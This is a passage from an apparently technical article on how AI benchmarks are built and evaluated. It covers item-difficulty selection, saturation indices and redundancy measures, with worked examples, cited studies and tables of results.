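| USACO | 13 | 307 | 93 | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.924 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 26 | 50 | 28 | 0.944 | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.860 |
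| CoreBench Hard | 38 | 45 | 15 | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.780 |
| Online Mind2Web | 22 | 300 | 95 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.612 | 0.808 |
| SciCode | 24 | 65 | 4 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.364 |

The mid-range rule's lead over random selection comes mostly from a few benchmarks. Without SciCode, the average correlation is 0.94 for the rule and 0.88 for random selection, and most of that difference comes from TAU-bench, CoreBench and Mind2Web. Items in those three benchmarks are also the least consistent in how they rank agents, which may be why the choice of items matters more there. On the other four benchmarks, the rule is within one standard deviation of the average random draw. Still, a designer who selects items at random gets one draw, not the average of a hundred. The worst draw on Mind2Web had a correlation of 0.54, while the rule never fell below 0.87 outside SciCode.

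The test's design also favours items of middling difficulty. An item that every agent passes or every agent fails adds the same amount to every agent's full score, so the full ranking depends only on items where agents differ. The mid-range rule keeps many of these. Ndzomga's results show that a designer can recover the full benchmark's ranking from fewer items, but they can't show that this ranking is correct.

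### Why the easiest items did well

According to the information formula, very easy items should be as useless as very hard ones. The easiest items did well because they weren't very easy on many of these benchmarks. If most items are too hard for most agents, the easiest third may have pass rates around 50%. All of the easiest items that Ndzomga selected on CoreBench Hard were also mid-range items, as were more than 90% of those on SWE-bench Verified and TAU-bench.

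USACO, a set of programming olympiad problems, is the exception. Many of its items are easy, and only 14% of the easiest selection was mid-range. The easiest items had a correlation of 0.861, worse than the random average of 0.924. Across the eight benchmarks, the mid-range rule's lead over the easiest items tended to be larger when fewer of the easiest items were mid-range (a correlation of −0.71, though with only eight points).

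SciCode, which tests scientific programming, has too few intermediate items for the rule to work, with only four of its 65 in the band. If each agent tries each item once, four items allow only five scores, so many of the 24 agents must tie. Ndzomga leaves SciCode out of the main results and advises designers to widen the band if it holds fewer than a tenth of the items, first to 25–75% and then to 15–85%. A shortage of intermediate items may be common. Hu and colleagues classify only 20% of GPQA items and 35% of items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as intermediate for the Qwen3 family.

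Ndzomga also tried other bands after the main experiment. A 10–90% band had a correlation of about 0.98 with the full ranking but removed only about 30% of the items. The 30–70% band had a correlation of 0.95 and removed 60%, and a 45–55% band removed 90% and did worse. These results don't identify the best band, because keeping more items usually reproduces the full ranking better, whatever their difficulty.

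### Why rankings survived and predicted scores did not

Ndzomga also used the selected items to predict each agent's full score, much less reliably than its rank. R² was 0.90 when one agent was left out at a time, but fell to 0.65 for agents with a new scaffold and 0.54 for a random fifth of the agents. The rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. These figures use the best selection method for each benchmark, which inflates them. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 and R² from 0.46 to 0.74.

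A new scaffold can change every agent's score without changing their order. Suppose three agents score 30, 40 and 50 on the selected items, and a formula fitted to older agents predicts full scores of 34, 42 and 50. With the new scaffold, their real full scores are 24, 32 and 40. The formula ranks the agents correctly, but each prediction is 10 points too high. R² is 1 − 300/128, or −1.3, which is worse than predicting the average real score for every agent. Ndzomga offers a uniform distortion like this as a possible explanation, and acknowledges that some scaffolds suit particular models. If a scaffold helped one agent much more than another, the ranking could change too.

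The hardest items predicted scores especially poorly, with an average R² of −3.36. If nearly all agents score zero on these items, the results provide little basis for predicting the agents' scores on the full benchmark.

A mix of difficulties seems safer than a narrow band for predicting scores. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing 32 of 295 items from OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software. Random sampling across difficulty levels predicted a held-out agent's score with an average error of 5.08 points, against 5.95 for plain random sampling and 8.08 for a method based on item response theory. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the item response theory method also had to estimate abilities from a curve fitted to only eight agents.

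### Where frontier models pull ahead

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 6,627 agent items. They defined an item's difficulty as one minus its average score over all runs and compared three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) with five weaker ones. The frontier models' lead was small on the easiest and hardest items and was largest at difficulties between 0.3 and 0.7.

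Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the same runs determine both the difficulty and the lead. With equal numbers of runs per model, an item with a difficulty of 0.95 has an average score of 5%. Even if the three frontier models earned all of it, they would average 13%, so their lead could not exceed 13 points. At a difficulty of 0.05, the limit is 8 points. At 0.6, the limit is 96 points, but the actual lead could still be small, so the peak is still informative.

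Shi and colleagues found 22.0% of items in the easiest tenth of the scale and 14.6% in the hardest, so more than a third of the collection does little to separate the two groups. These figures depend on the models and scaffolds they ran, and some of the hardest items were broken.

### Filters that keep what models fail

Many well-known benchmarks are built the opposite way, by looking for items that current models fail. SuperGLUE is an early example. By July 2019, the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above an estimated human score of 87.1. To build SuperGLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and asked researchers to propose others. They received about 30 proposals and discarded many for reasons such as licences or complicated formats. They tested the rest on people and on BERT, and dropped any that were too hard for people without extensive training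 or too easy for BERT.

The human test guards against choosing tasks that models fail only because they are impossible. People outscored the best baseline by nearly 20 points across the final eight tasks, but the gap closed quickly on some of them. In October 2020, *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* listed a score of 84.4 for RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on the reading task MultiRC, where the human estimate was 81.8.

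BIG-Bench Hard, from 2022, also used human scores to select tasks. Its designers started with BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that a program couldn't easily check. They also excluded any task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. The remaining 23 tasks contain 6,511 questions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

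Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that within three years, the best models were scoring above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and new model reports no longer included it. They also found shortcuts in its tasks. In one about shapes, for example, the answer was always "triangle" if the drawing instructions contained three line commands.

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one and kept revising it until two reference models, both versions of Gemini, scored below 70%. Making a task longer wasn't always enough. A reference model could evaluate logical expressions of any length by treating them as Python code, so the designers added statements that it first had to judge true or false. At release, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These are harmonic means, so a very low score on even one task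 lowers them sharply.

The new tasks separated those two models well but were too hard for small ones. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that a model with about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer to each task. Such scores are of little use for comparing small models.

### Removing what models pass

A designer can also start from an old benchmark and remove the easy questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this for MMLU in *MMLU-Pro*, after most leading models' scores had levelled off between 86% and 87%. They ran eight small models and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly, 5,886 in all. They then added harder questions, increased the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and had experts check for errors.

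GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from 1 point on MMLU to 9 points on MMLU-Pro. This increase can't be attributed entirely to the filter, because the questions and the options changed at the same time. GPT-4o had the best score when MMLU-Pro was released, with 72.6%. Leading models have since passed 90%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website Codesota.

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of an easy item. All seven reference models must answer it correctly, each with a confidence above 0.8. SMART filtering keeps a random 10% of these items, so that designers can still notice if a future model fails them, and removes the rest. It also removes near-duplicates and items that all seven models can answer without seeing the question. Filtering cut the science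 test ARC from 3,530 items to 1,097 and barely changed the ranking of 11 models.

The filter widened the gaps on ARC without adding evidence about which model is better. Qwen2-72B's lead over DBRX grew from 3.4 points to 9.8, but the test shrank from 3,530 items to 1,097, so the lead in correct answers fell slightly, from about 120 to 108. An item that both models pass doesn't help compare them, and removing it only widens the percentage gap. The benefit of the filter is that each model can be tested on fewer items.

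### Humanity's Last Exam and later filters

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) screened expert-written questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* against several leading models. They accepted an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, but allowed one model to get a multiple-choice question right, since it could have guessed. The models used for screening were therefore bound to score low at release, whatever their general ability.

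Newer filters are often less extreme. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, generated 2,200 questions and selected for human review the 1,013 that at most two of four models answered correctly. Exactly two models answered 610 of these correctly, so most of the pool was of medium difficulty by this rough measure. The designers suspected that some of the 147 questions no model answered correctly were ambiguous or invalid.

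*UQ* (2025) is an extreme example of choosing questions for their difficulty. It narrowed about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange communities down to 500. Future models have plenty of room to improve on a benchmark like this, but it has no answer key to score them against.

### Ranking today's models or leaving room for later ones

Middling and hard items serve different purposes, so the arguments for each are compatible. Take two items with a discrimination of 1, one with a difficulty of b = 0 and the other with b = 3. For a model with an ability of 0, the first item provides 0.25 units of information and the second provides 0.045. For a later model with an ability of 3, the first provides 0.045 and the second 0.25. A designer should therefore choose the first item to rank today's models, but include the second if the benchmark is meant to last.

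Some items can serve both purposes if the designer mainly cares about the best models. An item that these models pass 20% of the time provides 64% of the maximum information about them and leaves them a lot of room to improve. Weaker models will mostly fail it, so ranking them requires easier items too. The choice of items therefore depends on whose pass rate the designer uses. The best models may almost always pass an item that has a 50% pass rate among all models, and may find one with a 10% overall pass rate only moderately difficult.

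The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for training questions that combines both ideas. Beam's developers kept a question if a strong model solved it at least 12.5 percentage points more often than a weak one, or if the weak model never solved it. They wanted questions a model could learn from, and they regarded a weak model beating a strong one as a likely sign of a wrong but plausible answer key. The second condition lets in hard questions that the first misses, but it also lets in questions that neither model can solve, including any with a faulty answer key that the developers' other checks didn't catch.

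## Saturation: when the best models can no longer be told apart

A task on which the best models all get about the same score is of little use for ranking them. Researchers usually call such a task saturated, but some use the word for any task on which the top score is very high or models do as well as people.

### High scores, human-level scores and ties

The simplest definition of saturation is a top score above a fixed threshold. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) sets the threshold at 80%, and counts 27 benchmarks on which at least one model family has passed it and 25 on which none has. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses 90%. But a high top score doesn't mean that the other models are equally good. In a June table from R&D World (2026), four models score between 88.6% and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The test has 500 items, so the gap between the highest and lowest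 scores is about four standard errors.

The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, for example if the answer key contains mistakes. Krakauer fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores over time and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. These estimates are rough, since each is based on seven or eight data points. The same method gives an impossible ceiling of 104% for HumanEval, a programming test.

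Human performance is another common threshold for saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reject it because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models can still differ after they pass people. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable but well below that score.

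In the invented table, task A is saturated, with scores of 95% to 97%, and task E is stagnated, with scores of 1% to 3%. Only E can become better at telling models apart as they improve. Suppose both tasks have a discrimination of 1 and the next version of each of the five models gains 2 units of ability. On A, the highest score rises from 97% to 99.6% and the lowest from 95% to 99.3%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.3. On E, the highest score rises from 3% to 18.6% and the lowest from 1% to 6.9%, so the gap grows from 2 points to nearly 12.

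### Sensitivity at each level of ability

The difference follows from the Fisher information formula. For a task with n items, a discrimination of a and a score of s, it gives

uncertainty in ability = 1 / (a × √(n × s(1 − s)))

For a task with 500 items and a discrimination of 1, the uncertainty in a model's estimated ability is 0.09 at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%. Plotted against ability, the uncertainty forms a symmetric U, so it is as high at 1% as at 99%. Today's models are on the left side of the curve for task E and on the right side for task A. As models improve, task E will therefore measure them more precisely and task A less precisely.

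A designer can shape this curve when choosing items. If 1,000 items all have about the same difficulty, the task gives precise results for models near that level and imprecise ones for all other models. If the difficulties vary widely, the task stays useful for longer but is less precise at any one level.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top models are bunched with an index between 0 and 1. They take the five best scores on a benchmark and compare the gap between first and fifth with the noise they would expect in that gap. To estimate the noise, they replace the number of items, n, with a smaller effective size:

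effective size = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

The standard error of the gap, SE, is then

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / effective size )

where s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the index is

saturation index = e^(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index is 1 if the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

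A benchmark with 1,000 items might have a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 88%. The effective size is √1,000, or 31.6. The two values of s(1 − s) add up to 0.179, so the standard error is √(0.179/31.6), or 7.5 points. R is 4/7.5, or 0.53, and the index is 0.75, which counts as high saturation. If α is 1, the effective size is 1,000, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and R rises to 2.99. The index falls to about 0.0001, which counts as very low saturation.

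Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. The index with α = 0.5 and the index with α = 1 rank the 60 benchmarks in their study similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks keep the same label. Using the top three models instead of the top five leaves 48.3% with the same label. The five benchmarks that they present as case studies show the effect of α:

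| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

All five change labels, though their order stays the same. Even MATH-500, on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, drops from very high saturation to low.

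Akhtar and colleagues shrink n because benchmark sizes run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would otherwise almost always count as unsaturated. But a very large test can detect small gaps. A better argument for shrinking n is that scores vary with prompts and testing software, and adding items doesn't remove that variation.

The labels have no clear statistical meaning at either value of α. If five models were equal, chance would typically put the first and fifth about 1.6 standard errors apart. With α = 1, that gap gives an index of about 0.07, which counts as "low" saturation even though the models don't differ. With α = 0.5, the 4-point gap in the worked example counts as high saturation, although an ordinary significance test would detect it. The index is therefore safer for ranking benchmarks than for deciding which ones to drop.

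The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79%. If A and E have 500 items each, their indices are 0.89 and 0.80, so both count as highly saturated. A designer also has to check the top score to distinguish the two cases.

### Sixty benchmarks

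Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from major AI developers' reports. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, and very high on 14. The count of 29 depends on α, since setting α to 1 would lower every index.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The result for test size is partly circular because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items. For example, with top scores of 92% and 88%, the index is 0.91 for a test with 100 items and 0.41 for one with 10,000.

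The study found no detectable benefit from using free-form answers instead of multiple choice, or from keeping the test set private. The first comparison is reasonably balanced, with 31 benchmarks against 28, but the second includes only four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the underlying saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%, so privacy could help a great deal without the study detecting it. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age.

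A single snapshot of leaderboards can't show why older benchmarks are more saturated. Their questions have had longer to leak into training data, developers have had longer to tune models to them, and their designers wrote them for weaker models. All of these would produce the same pattern, so separating them would require scores from the same benchmarks over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that testing whether benchmarks now wear out faster, as is commonly believed, requires dated score histories and a definition fixed in advance.

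Saturation may also explain some of the gaps in leaderboards. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for MMLU or MATH-500. They may consider these tests too easy, but developers also omit benchmarks because of cost or marketing. If new models are missing, the top five on an old leaderboard may be old models.

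### Where the unsaturated benchmarks stand now

Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-Bench Hard, ARC-AGI (a series of visual puzzles) and Humanity's Last Exam as benchmarks still unsaturated at the time. This was doubtful for BIG-Bench Hard even then, because the best models had already passed 90% on it, according to Kazemi and colleagues.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC-AGI, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Four teams passed 85%.

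The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and puts agents in simple games without telling them the rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard test setup, and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

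Low scores can come from the test setup as well as from the models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The setup can even determine whether a benchmark looks saturated. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at reasoning efforts from medium to maximum, the model's scores ranged from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 98.4% to 99.9% in the other setup.

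Humanity's Last Exam has taken longer to saturate. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 53%, more than 7 points ahead of the next model. A later comparison by the software company Vellum covers three Anthropic models. Without tools, they score between 56.6% and 60.9%, a gap of about three standard errors on 2,500 items. With tools, they score between 63.6% and 65.0%, a gap of only one standard error, which is too small to tell them apart. All of these scores are well below 100%.

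### When to drop a task and when to keep it

A saturated task adds only noise to a ranking, but a small part of it can still be used to check new models for regressions. On 50 of its items, a model that would score 97% on the whole task typically misses one or two, while a model that has dropped to 80% misses about ten. Gupta and colleagues' filter keeps a tenth of the easiest items for this reason. A designer can report the check separately so that it doesn't affect the ranking.

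E is worth keeping for future models if its items are solvable, but some stagnated tasks may never separate models again. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the saturation index to several types of benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, but most writing benchmarks were highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that no model can get full marks because good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't specify. The scores are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because a leaderboard doesn't show whether a limit is permanent or temporary.

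### Reviving a saturated task

Adding items is the most direct remedy if the models really differ. M1 and M2 score 97% and 96% on A. A designer would need about 5,300 items instead of 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, though fewer would be enough if the two models tend to miss the same items. But more items of the same kind would leave scores just as close to 100%, so the next generation of models would probably tie again.

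Harder versions of a benchmark leave more room for scores to differ. In R&D World's table, the same four models span 6.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11.1 points on its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. But the two best, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, are within half a point of each other on both.

Some designers want new benchmarks to be extremely hard at launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. Such a benchmark leaves room for scores to rise, but at first it may rank models no better than E does. It is also expensive to write. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that many people can write easy and medium items, but hard ones need experts who can work near the limits of human knowledge and still establish a correct answer.

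A designer can also keep the items and score the answers more finely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SEAL* on four benchmarks, with eight nearly tied models on each. A language model compared the answers in a knockout tournament, using a checklist that became more detailed in later rounds. On one programming item, the checklist came to include whether the code rejects 3.0 when it should accept only integers. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings from comparing every pair of answers, and needed about 12 language-model calls per item instead of 28.

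This agreement shows that the tournament is a good shortcut, but not that the rankings are right, since a language model also judged the full set of pairs. Finer scoring can also change what a task measures. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in clarity, and a designer who ranks models on clarity is no longer measuring only whether they can solve the problem.

Models that tie on accuracy can still differ in cost and reliability. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, therefore argue against retiring saturated benchmarks. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. On a corrected version with 39 items, the best agent solved all of them and several others solved 38. Among the agents that solved 38, GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high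 reasoning effort.

The scaffold also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the 39 items with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 items.

Nadgir and colleagues had to correct the benchmark because they found that 15 of its original 45 items had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. These flaws were hard to detect earlier, when agents rarely got far enough to run into the errors or exploit the shortcuts.

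## Redundancy: when one task's results predict another's

A task can separate models well and still add little to a suite if other tasks already separate the same models in the same way. A task is redundant to the degree that results on other tasks predict its results. Two tasks can rank models the same way even if their content differs, and similar content doesn't guarantee similar rankings.

### Similar questions and similar results

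Two cybersecurity suites, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both ask models to name the group behind an attack and to rate how severe a software flaw is. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran the same ten models on both. The suites' rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of only 0.24 for naming attackers and 0.29 for rating flaws. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to scoring rules. For example, hacking groups often have several names, and the two suites treat these aliases differently.

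The opposite case is MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects include biology, physics and economics. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that the average rank correlation between subjects was 0.95, and that the correlation between mathematics and physics was 0.99. A model's rank in one subject therefore closely predicts its rank in the others.

Benchmark labels are also a poor guide to redundancy. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, while capability benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as those with the same label. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its ranking of models by accuracy is closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than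 to those from other bias tests.

Similar content is still some evidence that two tasks are redundant. Across the 23 tasks that Berriche and colleagues studied, similarity of content had a correlation of 0.516 with agreement between rankings. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures overlap in both content and rankings for individual items, and argues that each measure reveals copies that the other misses.

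### Three measures

Rank correlation between two tasks is the simplest measure of redundancy. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) averages each task's rank correlations with all the other tasks to get one figure per task. This average can miss a task that duplicates only one other. In a suite of 12, a task with a rank correlation of 1 with one task and 0 with the remaining ten gets an average of only 0.09.

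Pairwise correlations also miss redundancy when several tasks together predict a task that none of them predicts alone. R² from all the other tasks detects this, as long as the designer predicts each model's score with a formula fitted only to the other models. Otherwise, with five models, a formula that uses four tasks can fit any other task perfectly, even one filled with random numbers.

In the invented table, a line fitted to the B and C scores of M2 through M5 uses M1's score on B to predict that it will score 79 on C. Its actual score is 78. The same method predicts that M1 will score 72.5 on D, but it scored 52.

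A third measure is the number of principal components needed to capture nearly all the variation between models. After each task's scores are rescaled to the same spread, the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. For B, C and D, the first component captures 74% of the variation, the second 25%, and the third about 0.1%, so two components are enough for the three tasks.

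Real benchmark suites are redundant in the same way. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports how many components explain 90% of the variance: 2 for the 57 subjects of MMLU, 6 for 56 text-embedding tasks, and 8 for a pool of 114 benchmarks.

Sha and Zhao avoid choosing a cut-off such as 90%. If the components' shares of the variance are p₁, p₂ and so on, they calculate

effective number of dimensions = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

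This gives 1.6 for B, C and D, and 1.7 for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models.

Tasks can rank models differently even when the first component explains most of the variance. In the cybersecurity study, it explains 95.25%, yet two pairs of tasks barely agree on the ranking. This can happen when a few models score far below the rest on every task. The gap between those models and the rest then accounts for most of the variance, and the order of the remaining models has little effect on it.

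### An audit of 12 robotics benchmarks

Navasardyan and Davtyan applied all three measures to benchmarks of spatial reasoning and robotics. They chose 12 of the 51 benchmarks they had indexed, selecting ones that recent model reports often include and that cover different kinds of problem. They kept the 51 of 152 models that had scores on at least eight of the 12, and filled in 159 missing scores with their own runs.

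All 66 pairs of benchmarks had positive rank correlations, with an average of 0.487. Two pairs were near substitutes. The correlation was 0.876 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.93) between EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which ask about the layout of a single image, and 0.860 (0.73 to 0.93) between Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, the two pointing tests.

Next, they predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other 11, holding out one model at a time. R² ranged from 0.727 for Where2Place to 0.319 for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. EmbSpatial has a near substitute, but its R² was only 0.463. This may be because R² depends on the scores themselves, not just their order as rank correlation does. EmbSpatial's lowest score is almost four standard deviations below its mean, and one bad prediction of such a score can lower R² a lot while barely affecting the ranks.

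The first principal component of the robotics benchmark scores explained 55.2% of the variance. To find out what it represented, Navasardyan and Davtyan collected the same models' results on nine general tests, such as reading documents and answering science questions. The first principal component of those results had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the robotics one. After they removed the part of each robotics score that general ability predicted, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. Both near-substitute pairs still had correlations of about 0.8, so the benchmarks in each pair share something more specific than general ability.

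These overlaps affect the ranking. A plain average of the 12 benchmarks gives pointing two-twelfths of the weight and reasoning about video one-twelfth. This double counting explains why 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places when Navasardyan and Davtyan averaged each pair of near-substitute benchmarks into one score. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places, and Claude Sonnet 4, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose eight.

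### A rule for spread and new information

The audit also includes a rule for building a smaller suite. It gives each candidate benchmark a utility:

utility = Gini coefficient × (1 − R²)

The Gini coefficient measures spread, and R² measures how well the benchmarks already chosen predict the candidate. Because the rule multiplies the two parts, a benchmark with no spread or no new information has zero utility. The rule is greedy, so it adds the benchmark with the highest utility, recalculates the rest and repeats. At the first step, nothing has been chosen, so R² is zero and the rule picks the benchmark with the largest Gini coefficient.

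| Step | Benchmark | Gini | R² | Utility | Share of total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefSpatial-Bench | 0.343 | 0 | 0.343 | 38.8% |
| 2 | MindCube | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 54.6% |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 67.5% |
| 4 | BLINK | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.097 | 78.5% |
| 5 | Where2Place | 0.265 | 0.783 | 0.058 | 85.0% |

Where2Place has the second-largest Gini coefficient, but the rule skips it three times because RefSpatial-Bench already predicts most of its variance. Navasardyan and Davtyan stop after four benchmarks, which account for 78.5% of the total utility of all 12. The four cover pointing, combining several views of a scene, reasoning about video, and basic perception across images.

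The 78.5% figure is probably too high. The rule computes R² on the same models used to fit the regression, and by the last step the regression uses 11 benchmarks to fit 27 models. This makes benchmarks added late look more predictable than they are. RoboSpatial, for instance, has an R² of 0.816 when the rule adds it ninth, but 0.351 on held-out models. If the last eight benchmarks are scored with their held-out R² values, the first four account for roughly two-thirds of the total.

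The rule can also select both tasks in a near-substitute pair. When Navasardyan and Davtyan forced it to start with Where2Place, it still added RefSpatial-Bench fourth and moved BLINK down to fifth. About 75% of RefSpatial-Bench's variance was already predictable, but its Gini coefficient was large enough to make up for that. This start is realistic because Where2Place has the largest standard deviation of the 12 tasks and would come first under a rule that used standard deviations.

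### The rule on the invented table

A simplified version of the rule multiplies a task's standard deviation by 1 − r², where r is its correlation with the task already chosen. B has the largest standard deviation, 15.8, so it comes first. The other tasks then score as follows:

| Task | Standard deviation | r² with B | Utility after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| C | 15.1 | 0.993 | 0.11 |
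| D | 13.4 | 0.16 | 11.3 |
| E | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| F | 5.8 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

D comes second by a wide margin. C has more spread than D, but B's results predict C's almost perfectly. None of the other tasks reaches 0.4, so a designer would probably stop at two tasks.

M1 has the highest average across all six tasks, but on B and D alone M2 leads it by 72.5 to 66. M4 also passes M3, by 52.5 to 50. Both changes occur because D now has half the weight instead of a sixth.

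Whether the new ranking is better depends on why B doesn't predict D. D may measure a distinct skill, or its scores may be noisy, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these cases. If a designer copied B and added random errors with the same spread as B's own scores, the copy would measure nothing new. But its standard deviation would be about 22.4 and its r² with B about 0.5, so its utility would be 11.2, almost exactly the same as D's.

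The number of items in D helps show whether M2's 23-point lead over M1 could be due to luck in the choice of items. If D has 500 items, the lead is nearly eight standard errors, so luck can't explain it. If D has ten items, the lead is about one standard error, so luck could explain it.

Even a large task can have errors that recur on every run. The official software for one cybersecurity suite cut off Qwen3.6's output at the first line break, before the model had answered. When Berriche and colleagues fixed this and similar errors in handling the output, the score rose by 85.9 points. An error like this lowers a task's correlation with others and makes it look unique. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that a low R² in their audit could reflect noise, and that ruling this out would require repeated runs with different prompts, random seeds and rules for reading answers.

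### Twelve of 54 agent benchmarks

Shi and colleagues looked for redundancy among their 54 agent benchmarks, using the scores of eight models with two scaffolds each. They first chose the benchmark with the lowest average absolute correlation with the others, then repeatedly added the one whose highest correlation with any chosen benchmark was lowest. This rule ignores the spread of scores on each benchmark. Once they had chosen 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. They conclude that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent information.

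Difficulty did not predict which benchmarks were unique. The 12 unique ones include CodePDE, which tests whether models can write code to solve equations from physics, and StrongReject, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests. Models average 36% on CodePDE and 92% on StrongReject. BigCodeBench is difficult, but other benchmarks predict its scores to within about 3 points. A designer who picks the hardest benchmarks may therefore choose several that give the same information.

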